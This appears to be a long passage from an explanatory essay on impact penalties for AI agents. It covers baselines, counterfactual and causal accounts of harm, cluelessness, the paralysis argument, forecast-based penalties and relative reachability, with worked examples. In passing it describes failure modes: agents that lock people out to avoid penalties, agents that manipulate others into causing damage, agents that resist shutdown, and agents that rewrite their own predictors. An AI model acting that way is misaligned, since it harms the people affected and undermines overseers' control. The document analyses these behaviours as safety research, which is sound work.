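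An expectation baseline could work without a list of values, since people can expect a robot to leave the furniture alone without naming each piece. But expectations adapt to bad behaviour. If a robot breaks vases often enough, its owners will come to expect it, and the next broken vase will no longer count as impact. To rule this out, a designer has to base the baseline on what people are entitled to expect, which requires a judgement about what the agent should do.

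### A baseline for judging performance

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* avoids the no-op by describing how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent. In the example of the car taken over on the highway, the human keeps driving. It defines the *baseline value* as how good that course of events is by the designer's own preferences. An agent does damage if it achieves less than this value and is beneficial if it achieves more, even if it falls far short of the best possible result.

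A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value, but it hasn't caused a catastrophe. To measure degrees of badness, the paper adds an *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events that has no connection to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a world whose blocks are chosen at random, with no city in it. Performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

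V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

where V∅ is the baseline value, V⊥ is the orthogonal value and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefit of the world's present arrangement and of what people would have gone on to do with it.

The paper calculates this for a 48-by-48 grid in which past human activity has brought the world near a desirable square and further activity tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from expected improvements. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 therefore loses half the benefit, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

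An agent that achieves more than 7.8 on the grid beats the baseline, which is a success under the definition. An impact penalty that counts all changes would penalize the agent for whatever it changed to get there. The definition distinguishes improvement from damage because it includes the designer's true reward function, which impact penalties are meant to work without. It can be used to analyse when agents are dangerous, but a designer couldn't use it today to calculate a penalty to subtract from an agent's reward.

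The values in the definition are averages over a *prior*, a probability distribution over how the world works, what state it is in and what the designer wants. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that the prior should express the uncertainty of the designer or some third party, although many researchers treat a prior as the agent's initial beliefs. The designer chooses the agent's beliefs when building it, so those beliefs are part of what is being evaluated and can't also be the standard. Suppose a designer builds a robot that is certain nobody cares about vases. Smashing every vase in the house loses nothing under the robot's prior, but it loses a good deal under the designer's, which gives some probability to people caring about vases.

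Besides lacking facts, designers may know what they like but not which line-by-line specification would capture it, because they haven't had time to write one. The paper calls this *specification uncertainty* and attributes all uncertainty about the reward function to it. This assumption is generous, since it implies that people could fully specify their preferences if they had enough time.

### Harm compared with a default

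A separate line of work asks whether an action harmed somebody, which also requires a comparison. On the *counterfactual* account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson gave this account a formal version in 2022, using causal models to compare an action with a default. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, write the expected harm of a decision d₁ compared with a default d₀ as

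Ω(d₁, d₀) = E[ max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d₁)} ]

where Y(d) is how well off the person would be after decision d, and E is the average over everything uncertain. The formula compares the two outcomes case by case, and the maximum replaces negative differences with zero, so benefits to some people don't cancel harm to others. Bellot and colleagues let Y be only 0 or 1, but the same calculation works on a finer scale.

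Suppose the agent steers late into the bend, scrapes the barrier and breaks the passenger's wrist. Score this outcome 60, with 0 for a fatal crash and 100 for an unhurt passenger. The harm then depends on the default:

- If the default is letting go of the wheel, the passenger would have died. The harm is max{0, 0 − 60} = 0.
- If the default is a careful expert who would have braked earlier, the passenger would have been unhurt. The harm is 100 − 60 = 40.
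- If the default is an ordinary driver who would have had an even chance of getting through unhurt or crashing fatally, the harm is 40 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, or 20 on average.

The agent did the same thing each time. Its outcome of 60 is better than the ordinary driver's average of 50, but the agent still does harm compared with that driver, because in half the cases the passenger would have been better off with the driver.

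This makes harm hard to measure, since nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients recover on a standard drug and 80 out of 100 similar patients recover on a new one. If the same patients would recover on either drug, the new drug harms nobody. If everyone who fails to recover on the new drug would have recovered on the standard one, the new drug harms 20 in 100. In general, the proportion harmed lies between max{0, p₀ − p₁} and min{p₀, 1 − p₁}, where p₀ and p₁ are the recovery rates under the default and the new treatment.

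Using bounds of this type, Bellot and colleagues conclude that data on an AI system's behaviour can narrow down, but not fully determine, how much harm the system expects its decisions to do. However, the bounds printed in their theorem don't match their definition of harm. If everyone does well after the new decision, nobody has been harmed, but the printed lower bound equals the default's success rate.

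Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty of β · HR from the outcome, where HR is the *harm rate*, the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each stage it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the average harm rate. Over the eight treatments, the penalised totals are 30 − 4β and 29 − 2β, so the agent chooses the second plan when β is above 0.5.

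Li and colleagues also tested the method on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. At β = 3, the outcome was 5.32 and the harm rate was 12%. At β = 7, they were 5.10 and 6.5%. These figures assume that a patient's outcomes under different drugs are uncorrelated given the patient's recorded condition. This can't be confirmed from the data, and at β = 5 the estimated harm rate rises from 8% to 11% when the assumed correlation goes from 0 to 1.

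The formula resembles an impact penalty, but it only covers outcomes that somebody has decided to score. In the HIV study, that score measures how well the treatment works. A policy that ruined the patients' sleep would incur no penalty if sleep wasn't part of the score.

Counterfactual comparison also gives a strange result when two causes compete. Suppose one robot smashes a vase a second before another robot would have smashed it. The owner would have lost the vase anyway, so the formula assigns the first robot zero harm. The second robot never touched the vase, so it did no harm either, and under this formula neither robot is responsible for the broken vase.

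Beckers, Chockler and Halpern answered such cases in 2022 with an account based on causation. At its core are two conditions. Action x harms somebody by bringing about outcome o if

- u(o) < d, meaning that the outcome is worse for that person than a default level of well-being d; and
- doing x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

Their test of causation can hold some of the actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the second robot never touched the vase. If we hold that fixed and remove the first robot's action, the vase survives, so the first robot caused the breakage and did harm.

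This account still needs a default, but the default, d, is now a level of well-being instead of an action. Suppose a self-driving car passes a hitchhiker without stopping. Driving past leaves the hitchhiker worse off than stopping would, so it counts as harm under the counterfactual formula. If d is the hitchhiker's condition before the car appeared, driving past isn't harm under the causal account unless it makes that condition worse. If d is the condition of somebody with a lift home, driving past can count as harm again. Causal models can show what led to an outcome, but choosing d also requires a judgment about how much the hitchhiker was owed, which the models don't provide.

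### When other people react to the agent

An agent's actions often have effects that depend on what other people do. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to the left, which brings it within a visitor's reach, and the visitor decides to break it. The vase would be whole if the robot had done nothing, so a penalty that compares the outcome with doing nothing penalizes the robot for the visitor's decision. This gives the robot a reason to prevent any human action that would add to its penalty, for example by locking the visitor out of the room. Researchers call this behaviour *clinginess*.

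Turner tried to separate the agent's effects from other people's. He compared what happens after each of the agent's actions with what would happen if the agent stopped there, allowing for how people respond to what they see. In his proposal, the visitor's choice to break the vase doesn't count against the robot. He assumed that the agent could perfectly predict people's behaviour and the consequences of its own actions, so the proposal shows how well these effects could be separated under ideal conditions and isn't a method for a real robot.

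Even with perfect prediction, the proposal leaves a loophole. If the robot isn't penalized for what people do, it can get them to do the damage. It could threaten the visitor or persuade the visitor that the vase is worthless, and incur no penalty when the visitor breaks the vase. Turner concluded that the designer faces a trade-off, because penalizing an agent for everybody's side effects gives it a reason to take away other people's freedom, but exempting it from the effects of other people's actions is safe only if it does not want to manipulate anyone.

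Influence comes in degrees, which makes it hard to find a rule between these extremes that penalizes the agent for coercion but not for what others freely decide. An agent might start a forest fire itself, persuade somebody to start one, say something that predictably provokes somebody into starting one, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, the fire would not have happened without the agent. Turner doubted that any rule could separate acceptable from unacceptable influence without value judgements.

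He mentioned the *Shapley value* as a possible way forward. This rule from game theory divides a joint result among the participants by giving each the average of what they add across every order in which they could have joined. In the vase example, neither the push nor the blow breaks the vase without the other, so whoever comes second adds the whole loss. Averaged over both orders, the robot and the visitor are each responsible for half, regardless of who actually acted first. But the split would be the same if the robot had forced the visitor at gunpoint to strike the vase, because the calculation considers only who was needed for the result, not how free they were to refuse.

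### Whether a baseline is a value judgement

In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi asked whether a baseline should be given a value of its own, because the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian at the red light, what should not. Vika replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. If somebody would have died even if nobody had deployed the agent, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact penalties are designed to avoid.

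This position is strong when the facts determine a single default. Whether the person at the sushi belt would eat the sushi without the robot's help is a factual question, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether eating sushi is good. If an agent's job is to rescue swimmers, the designer can reward rescues and doesn't need a baseline in which nobody drowns.

Without the agent, however, the car's wheel could go slack or stay at its last angle, the car could stop automatically, or a human could drive. No fact about the road determines which of these is the baseline. A designer who picks the human driver over the slack wheel does so because crashes are bad. Adding a large negative reward for crashing would stop the agent from letting go, but the impact penalty would still compare its actions with a crash. A measure that counts all changes would still penalize the agent for steering, while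 one that counts only losses would barely penalize it for damage less severe than the crash.

adamShimi also suggested avoiding the choice by comparing each possible next state with the present one. Hitting the pedestrian would then be a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this idea but saw a serious drawback. At present the agent is running and can avoid being switched off, so allowing a shutdown would be a large loss of attainable utility, and the penalty would encourage the agent to resist it.

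Vika is therefore right about what a baseline does once the designer has chosen it, but for agents like the car, the choice depends on values. Choosing a baseline still demands much less of the designer than listing everything worth protecting. A designer who decides that the human driver is the right comparison has made one judgement, and the penalty can then cover fences, flower beds and other cars that the designer never considered.

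## Whether unforeseeable consequences cancel out

A robot carrying a box across a room makes somebody wait a moment in the doorway, and that person then leaves the house slightly later and meets different people. Whichever baseline the designer chooses, the actual world soon differs from it in countless unforeseeable ways. Moral philosophers have met the same difficulty with human actions, and one common answer is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and people can ignore them. A designer might hope that an impact penalty can ignore them for the same reason.

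### The cancellation argument

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a consequence of the pause. Greaves argues that the number of people affected grows with each generation, whereas some earlier philosophers had compared remote effects to ripples on a pond, which soon die away.

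The actual effects don't cancel either. Greaves compares them to a *random walk*, a series of steps that each go up or down by 1 with equal chance. Some steps offset others, but the average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 after 100 steps to about 800 after a million. If helping the old lady is worth 1, the net unforeseen effect will almost certainly be larger. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that either act will turn out better.

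What cancels is the *expected* difference, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose one possible effect is a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, whose rule would do an amount of harm D. Let p be the probability that helping the old lady leads to the dictator and walking on doesn't, and let q be the probability of the reverse. This possibility changes the expected value of helping, relative to walking on, by

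(q − p) · D

For every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does, so p equals q and the result is zero however large D is. If the same holds for every unforeseeable effect, the decision depends only on the foreseeable ones.

James Lenman objected in 2000 that this kind of reasoning needs the principle of indifference, which he thinks is false. Greaves agrees that it needs some version of the principle. Without one, there would be nothing wrong with feeling 90% sure, for no reason, that helping was the act that led to the dictator. She also agrees that the unrestricted principle contradicts itself when people divide the same possibilities in different ways, but she thinks this refutes only the unrestricted version. Somebody who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should still give heads a probability of one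 half. Statisticians often start from "flat" probabilities when they interpret medical trials, and a patient who rejected every such assumption would have no grounds for following the doctor's advice.

Greaves admits that nobody has stated exactly which restricted version is correct. Her defence relies on recognising good cases when they come up. The case of the old lady is convincing because the two stories about the dictator differ only in which act comes first.

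Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks that exact equality is too strict a requirement even here, because helping the old lady makes it more likely that you will befriend her or fall in love with her son. He therefore proposes a weaker condition for what Greaves calls *simple cluelessness*, namely that there is no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of either act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

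Friederich also explains why such effects seem to matter so little. A causal link is *sensitive* if small changes in the background would break it, and *insensitive* otherwise. Flicking a switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather, so that link is insensitive. If a child exists because somebody helped an old lady, the child's existence also depends on a vast number of other details, such as the timing of each traffic light, so singling out the help as the cause would be arbitrary.

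### When reasons point both ways

Greaves herself worries about *complex cluelessness*. In these cases, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds a person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children too, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other people have. There are serious arguments both for and against a larger population being good. Greaves also mentions the worry that foreign funding for health care weakens the pressure on governments to provide it. These effects could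 be larger than the benefit to the child.

Indifference doesn't help us decide whether the world is overpopulated. The story in which moving your hand causes a hurricane has an exact counterpart in which keeping it still does. The arguments for and against overpopulation don't match in this way, and no plausible principle requires a probability of one half whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

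A small bias is enough to prevent cancellation when there are many effects. Suppose an action has a million effects, each worth 1 or −1, and the probability of −1 is 0.501 instead of 0.5. The expected total is then −2,000, more than twice the average size of the random variation around it. Somebody who can't tell whether the probability is 0.501 or 0.499 doesn't know whether the expected total is −2,000 or 2,000.

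Greaves explores one way to represent this state of mind, which uses a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A person keeps every function that the evidence doesn't rule out. If one action is better under some of them and worse under others, the evidence doesn't settle which action has the better expected consequences. Greaves leaves open whether this is the right account. A sceptic could reply that a rational person should choose one probability and act on it.

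### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

In the dictator example, somebody has at least described the dictator. Unawareness is a harder case, because the person can't write down p and q for a possibility that has never occurred to them. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also titled *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument he had developed at length in an earlier series. It has three premises:

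- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
- Our understanding of the consequences across the whole universe is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one action to another, although other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

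DiGiovanni argues that our ignorance about unimagined consequences is no reason to assume that they cancel out too. Not knowing whether an effect is good or bad, he says, is different from knowing that the good and bad possibilities balance. He adds that any apparent balance disappears as soon as we discover something new. If the owner of a cleaning robot learns that its cleaning fluid kills fish, for example, it becomes more likely that the fluid also does harm that nobody has found yet.

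Unforeseen consequences may cancel out in expectation before a discovery even if they don't afterwards. Suppose a bad discovery would lower the owner's estimate by 4 and a good one would raise it by 4. If both are equally likely, the expected change today is zero. If the bad discovery has a probability of 0.6, the expected change is −0.8. DiGiovanni seems right on the narrower point that the owner needs a reason to choose 0.5 over 0.6, and that not having thought of any such discovery isn't one.

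Economists have tried to extend the theory of choice to consequences that a person can't yet imagine. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, assign these consequences a utility and a probability of being discovered. On such a theory, the unimagined consequences of two actions cancel only if both actions are equally likely to produce them, which is doubtful when one action is familiar and the other is new. Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, argue that people who suspect they have missed something may violate the *sure-thing principle*, which allows them to ignore circumstances in which two options have the same result. If they suspect that the results only look the same, they may reasonably take those circumstances into account.

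Other critics accept that people can't settle on exact probabilities but dispute the conclusion that no action is better than another. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition that attracted 76 essays critiquing DiGiovanni's argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that some preferences remain even when a person has a set of probability functions. Suppose there are two functions and three actions. The first action has expected values of 10 and 0 under the two functions, the second has 0 and 10, and the third has 4 and 4. No action is better than another under both functions. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 5 under both, which is better than the third action's 4.

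Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of preference. One of his formulas takes the range of expected values for each action, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of the half-widths. If one action's range runs from −1 to 9 and another's from −2 to 2, the first is better to degree 4/7. The other second-placed essay defended *bracketing*, which bases a decision on the individuals for whom one can tell which action is better and ignores the others.

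The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said the essays hadn't changed their minds significantly. For example, Jesse Clifton, another judge, doubted that anyone could locate the ends of Vinding's ranges. The dispute remains open, but it concerns the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni doesn't extend his conclusion to simpler problems where people understand the mechanisms and have a record of success. A kitchen robot's work is much closer to those problems than the work of an agent that can affect an entire economy.

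### Signed and unsigned differences

Even where cancellation works for a person choosing between two actions, it may not work for a penalty. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the works discussed here. Suppose an action moves 100 unforeseen variables, each up or down by 1 with equal chance, compared with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Write Δᵢ for the change in variable i. There are at least three ways to add up the changes:

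- Adding them with their signs gives an expected total of zero, because ups and downs offset each other: E[Σ Δᵢ] = 0.
- Adding their sizes gives 100, because every variable has moved by 1: E[Σ |Δᵢ|] = 100.
- Adding only the downward moves gives 50 on average: E[Σ max{0, −Δᵢ}] = 50.

The cancellation argument uses a signed total, where a benefit in one place can make up for a harm in another. This works because the person deciding has a view about what is good. The designer of an impact penalty usually has no such view about the unforeseen variables, and wants the penalty to work without one. A signed total would also let the agent make up for smashing a vase by tidying a shelf. So designers take absolute values or count only losses, and under either rule the random changes add up instead of cancelling.

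The vase example, in which the straight path scored 46 and the detour 44, shows what this does to the agent. Suppose that either route also disturbs the same 100 variables, and the designer applies the penalty once, at the end. The scores become

- 46 − 101β for the straight path, which also breaks the vase;
- 44 − 100β for the detour;
- 0 for doing nothing.

The robot still prefers the detour to the straight path only when β is above 2, but at β = 2 the detour already scores −156, so the robot stays where it is. It moves only when β is below about 0.46, and then it takes the straight path and breaks the vase, so no penalty strength produces the detour. This happens with as few as 22 disturbed variables, or 44 if the penalty counts only losses.

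The designer could exempt the first 100 units of impact from the penalty. This would solve the problem if every action disturbed exactly 100 variables. But if a gentler action disturbed only 60, the agent could take it and do 40 units of deliberate damage without penalty.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow into large differences. The agent doesn't act unless the penalty is very weak, and then it may cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic effects. They add that the problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving, have these effects. If only firing a weapon had them, a penalty that prevented firing would hardly interfere with the agent's work.

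Describing the world more coarsely, such as by recording the weather in each city instead of the position of each air molecule, helps only to a limited extent, because a small disturbance can eventually change a city's weather too. Lindner and colleagues also point out that an advanced agent may learn its own description of the world, in which case the designer no longer controls how detailed it is.

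Attainable utility avoids part of the problem because each of its values is already an average over what may happen later. If the agent's movement will change next month's weather in some unknown way, that average may be the same whether or not the agent moves. But if the penalty compares an actual storm with a simulated sunny day, the averages differ, and the agent is penalized for the storm.

### The Paralysis Argument

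Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, find a similar problem in ordinary morality. Many people accept a constraint against doing harm, which Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defines as a stronger reason against doing harm than against merely allowing it. Most of them also hold that reasons against harming outweigh reasons to benefit. In the core passage of their argument, reproduced in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill observe that nobody has more reason to expect indirect benefits than indirect harms. Since almost everything a person does causes many indirect harms, they infer that people who hold both views should try to do as little as possible.

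In the example with 100 variables, let each upward move be a benefit and each downward move a harm, and let a harm count k times as much as a benefit. The expected total is

50 − 50k

If losses and benefits have equal weight (k = 1), the expected total is zero and the cancellation argument holds. If losses count double (k = 2), the total is −50. With a million variables, even k = 1.01 gives −5,000. A penalty that counts only losses is even more lopsided, because it ignores benefits altogether.

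People also need a reason to think that staying in bed is better, since staying in bed has unforeseeable effects too. In the Paralysis Argument, the reason is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In an impact penalty, the baseline provides the reason. If the designer compares the agent's actions with the no-op, the no-op has no impact by definition, whatever happens afterwards.

Mogensen and MacAskill find their own conclusion absurd and ask what someone who rejects it could give up. One reply is that people aren't responsible for distant effects that depend on other people's free choices. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Mogensen and MacAskill consider several versions of this reply and reject them all. Exempting such effects from an impact penalty would also bring back Turner's loophole, in which the agent gets other people to do the damage. Friederich's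 distinction might support a narrower exemption, only for effects that a slight change in the background would have prevented. A fire that the agent threatened somebody into starting would still count, because the threat would have worked under many conditions.

Another reply is that everyday actions do more good than harm overall. But according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, people lose track of indirect effects too quickly to assume this.

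Mogensen and MacAskill favour accepting a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* explains why a constraint on harm can allow this. It may be wrong to kill one person to save three but permissible to kill one to save billions, because the benefit is so much larger relative to the harm. A large enough expected benefit could therefore outweigh an action's many indirect harms.

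The equivalent for an agent is a larger task reward. If the reward for reaching the goal is 500 instead of 50, the robot takes the detour at any β between 2 and about 4.9, even with 100 chaotic variables. But the larger reward also makes it more willing to do damage. At β = 3, a robot with no harmless route would accept up to 64 units of deliberate damage to reach the goal, compared with 14 under the original reward and no chaotic variables. A larger benefit gives a person a real reason to act, but here the designer has raised the reward only to get the robot moving, without the goal becoming any more valuable.

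### Comparing forecasts instead of outcomes

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the charge for chaos by comparing forecasts, as in their breakfast example. Random noise has a tiny chance of keeping their agent switched off, so it is possible to ask what the world would probably be like in either case. Worlds that agree on every variable in the designer's list form a *cell*, and the penalty is

R = max_c | P(c | on) − P(c | off) |

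where c is a cell, and P(c | on) and P(c | off) are the probabilities that the world ends up in it when the agent is on and off. The formula takes the largest difference for any cell.

If the 100 unforeseen variables are like hidden fair coins, and acting turns every coin over, then each variable is certain to change, which is why adding up the sizes of the changes gave 100. But a fair coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails after it is turned over. Every pattern of heads and tails has the same probability whether the agent is on or off, so R is zero.

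If the description contains only the vase, breaking it lowers the probability of "whole" from 1 to 0, and R is 1. Adding one hidden coin splits each cell in two and reduces R to one half. Each further coin halves R again, so with 100 coins R would be almost 0 for the broken vase. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula could also work. One such version adds up the differences for all the cells and divides by two. This gives 1 for the broken vase however many coins there are, and still gives 0 for the coins alone. With this version, the robot takes the detour whenever β is above 2, as it did in the example without chaos.

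The method works because it averages over background conditions. If the causal link between an action and an outcome is sensitive in Friederich's sense, the action might cause a storm under some conditions and prevent one under others, so the averaged forecast changes little. Insensitive effects, such as breaking a vase by knocking it over, occur under most conditions and so remain after averaging.

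Comparing whole forecasts is also stricter than comparing average results. Suppose a robot bets a household's savings on a fair coin toss. The savings will either double or disappear, so the average change is zero, and a signed total would also be zero. But R is 1, because the savings are certain to change when they would certainly have stayed the same without the robot. Unforeseeable effects go unpenalized only if the outcome would have been just as uncertain without the agent.

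Armstrong and Levinstein offer a second version that is closer to the cancellation argument. It uses a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds by a different standard, and compares the expected score under each one with the agent on and with it off. The penalty is the largest difference. Good and bad effects can cancel within a single standard, but a gain by one standard can't make up for a loss by another. The fair bet doesn't change the expected amount of money, but it is still penalized if one of the standards is whether the family can still pay the rent.

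### What the agent can't predict

The agent makes all these forecasts itself. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as an advantage, because an agent that can't predict an effect will make similar forecasts with and without it, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But relying on the agent's forecasts is also why the poisonous cleaning fluid wasn't penalized, and it can leave an effect unpenalized even when somebody else could easily predict it.

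Suppose a robot has to turn an unlabelled valve to finish its task. The valve also controls the water supply to a greenhouse, and the robot doesn't know whether the water is currently on or off. The greenhouse has an even chance of getting water whether or not the robot turns the valve, so the penalty is zero, even though turning it is certain to reverse the supply. By Greaves's argument, the two possibilities would cancel. That may be reasonable for a single choice between turning the valve and leaving it alone, but the robot could also have looked at the pipe first to find out whether the water was on.

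The penalty may even discourage the robot from checking the pipe. If the penalty uses the robot's beliefs at the moment it acts, a robot that has checked knows what turning the valve will do and is penalized for the difference, while one that hasn't checked incurs no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related worry about an agent that rewrites the part of itself that makes predictions. They mention the argument that an agent committed to low impact would preserve this commitment, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

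The designer can detect the robot turning the valve by recording the water supply both before and after the robot acts. The sequence "on, then off" is impossible if the robot leaves the valve alone and has a probability of one half if the robot turns it. But the designer has to think of recording the water supply. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions or billions of recorded variables, a powerful agent couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. This is plausible because a takeover would affect stock prices and electricity use, but a poisoned garden pond is much less likely to affect any recorded variable.

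In another version of their proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein distinguish the agent from an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. The agent estimates how different the ideal predictor's two forecasts would be:

R = E′[ | P(g | on) − P(g | off) | ]

Here g is a future event, P is the ideal predictor's probability, and E′ is the agent's own estimate. If the ideal predictor knows the valve's position, one of its two forecasts for the greenhouse is 1 and the other is 0. The robot doesn't know which is which, but it knows they differ by 1, so it is penalized whether or not it checks the pipe.

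Unfortunately, a predictor that knows enough can also work out what every puff of air will do to the weather. Its forecasts would then differ after almost any action, and the penalty would again favour doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that such a predictor might always detect the agent. They therefore suggest measuring how much evidence from the future it would need before it could tell that the agent had been on. An agent that reorganises the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small random sample would reveal it, while a more modest agent might take far more evidence to detect. (Needing more evidence indicates less impact, so the penalty has to fall as this amount rises.)

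The agent therefore becomes too cautious if its designer assumes that every difference between two actual outcomes matters, or uses a predictor that can trace chaotic effects. It ignores unforeseen harms if the designer assumes that anything the agent can't forecast is equally likely with or without it. A designer could aim between the two by specifying a predictor that knows the plumbing and the chemistry of cleaning fluids but not the position of every air molecule. The designer would have to decide what the agent ought to know, but wouldn't need to list what people value. A predictor limited to present knowledge would still miss a poison that nobody has discovered.

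Complex cluelessness makes it harder to set a penalty that is neither too strict nor too lax, because even a well-informed predictor may be unable to settle on a single forecast. Suppose the evidence allows anything from a 10% to a 60% chance that a new pesticide will wipe out a local insect, and the chance without it is 30%. The pesticide could then change the chance by anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points. A penalty based on the largest difference will discourage most new actions, since evidence about them is usually thin. A penalty based on the smallest will ignore the risk to the insect, because 30% lies within the range and the smallest difference is therefore zero. The midpoint of the range, 35%, gives a difference of 5 points, but the evidence doesn't favour the midpoint over any other number in the range.

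## Giving equal weight to states, goals or future tasks

A designer who can't forecast which consequences will matter can still measure which options the agent has removed. If the agent breaks a vase, nobody can put flowers in it next week, whether or not anyone would have wanted to. Three methods measure lost options like this one without needing a list of valuable outcomes. Relative reachability gives equal weight to all possible states, attainable utility preservation to a set of goals, and the future-task method to the tasks the agent might have to do next.

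### One destination or all of them

The *reachability* of state y from state x measures how easily the agent can get from one to the other:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π, E is the average over chance outcomes, and taking the maximum means using the best policy for getting there. Each step multiplies the result by γᵣ. In the undiscounted version γᵣ is 1, so R is the probability that the agent can ever arrive.

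Unreachability uses only one destination, the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

If the agent breaks a vase that is whole in the baseline, it cannot return to the baseline state, so R is 0 and d is 1. Breaking a hundred vases gives the same values. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault *magnitude insensitivity*. It matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. A cooking agent that has cracked one egg already has the maximum penalty, so setting fire to the kitchen would not increase it.

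The Box grid tests for this fault. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the agent can push it down or to the right. Pushing it down gives the shorter path but leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer, and the agent can later push the box back. But the agent is then on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore make the baseline state unreachable and receive the same penalty of 1. The agent loses a point for each move, so it takes the shorter path.

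Relative reachability replaces the single destination with every state in the environment:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max{0, R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s)}

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula measures how much harder s is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. It then averages these losses over all states, so each state has a weight of 1/|S|, and a state with a tidy kitchen counts as much as one with broken china.

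In the Box grid, pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else. Pushing it right rules out far fewer states, so the penalty is smaller. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 under all three baselines. Agents penalized with unreachability scored 0 under all three, the same as agents with no penalty.

The comparison has to go state by state, because *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's choices influence what happens next, can stay the same when the agent loses one option and gains another. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. This destroys the sushi but might not change the agent's empowerment. Relative reachability counts the lost sushi states and ignores gains, so the new vase states don't offset the loss.

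### How relative reachability saturates

Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but each additional broken vase soon adds very little to the penalty. The following calculation doesn't come from Krakovna and colleagues' paper. Suppose the only things that vary in a room are n vases, each either whole or broken, so the room has 2ⁿ states. The agent can break any vase but can't mend one, and reachability is undiscounted.

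While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all 2ⁿ states. After it breaks j vases, it can reach only the states in which those j vases are broken, and there are 2ⁿ⁻ʲ of these. The share of states it has lost is

d = 1 − 2ⁿ⁻ʲ / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ʲ

This gives 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.875 for three and 0.999 for ten. These values don't depend on how many vases the room held. Each further break adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds less than 0.001. The measure *saturates*, meaning it gets so close to its maximum that more damage hardly changes it.

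The stepwise baseline doesn't help. It penalizes the agent for each broken vase separately, but each penalty is still a share of all 2ⁿ states, so the penalties are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Discounting doesn't help either. If breaking a vase takes one step and γᵣ is 0.99, the first vase accounts for slightly more than half of the largest possible penalty.

Saturation causes trouble when a task requires some damage. Suppose the vase is in the cook's kitchen, the omelette is worth 50 points, walking round the vase loses 2 points, and the designer applies the penalty once, at the end. Each egg is either whole or broken, and so is the vase.

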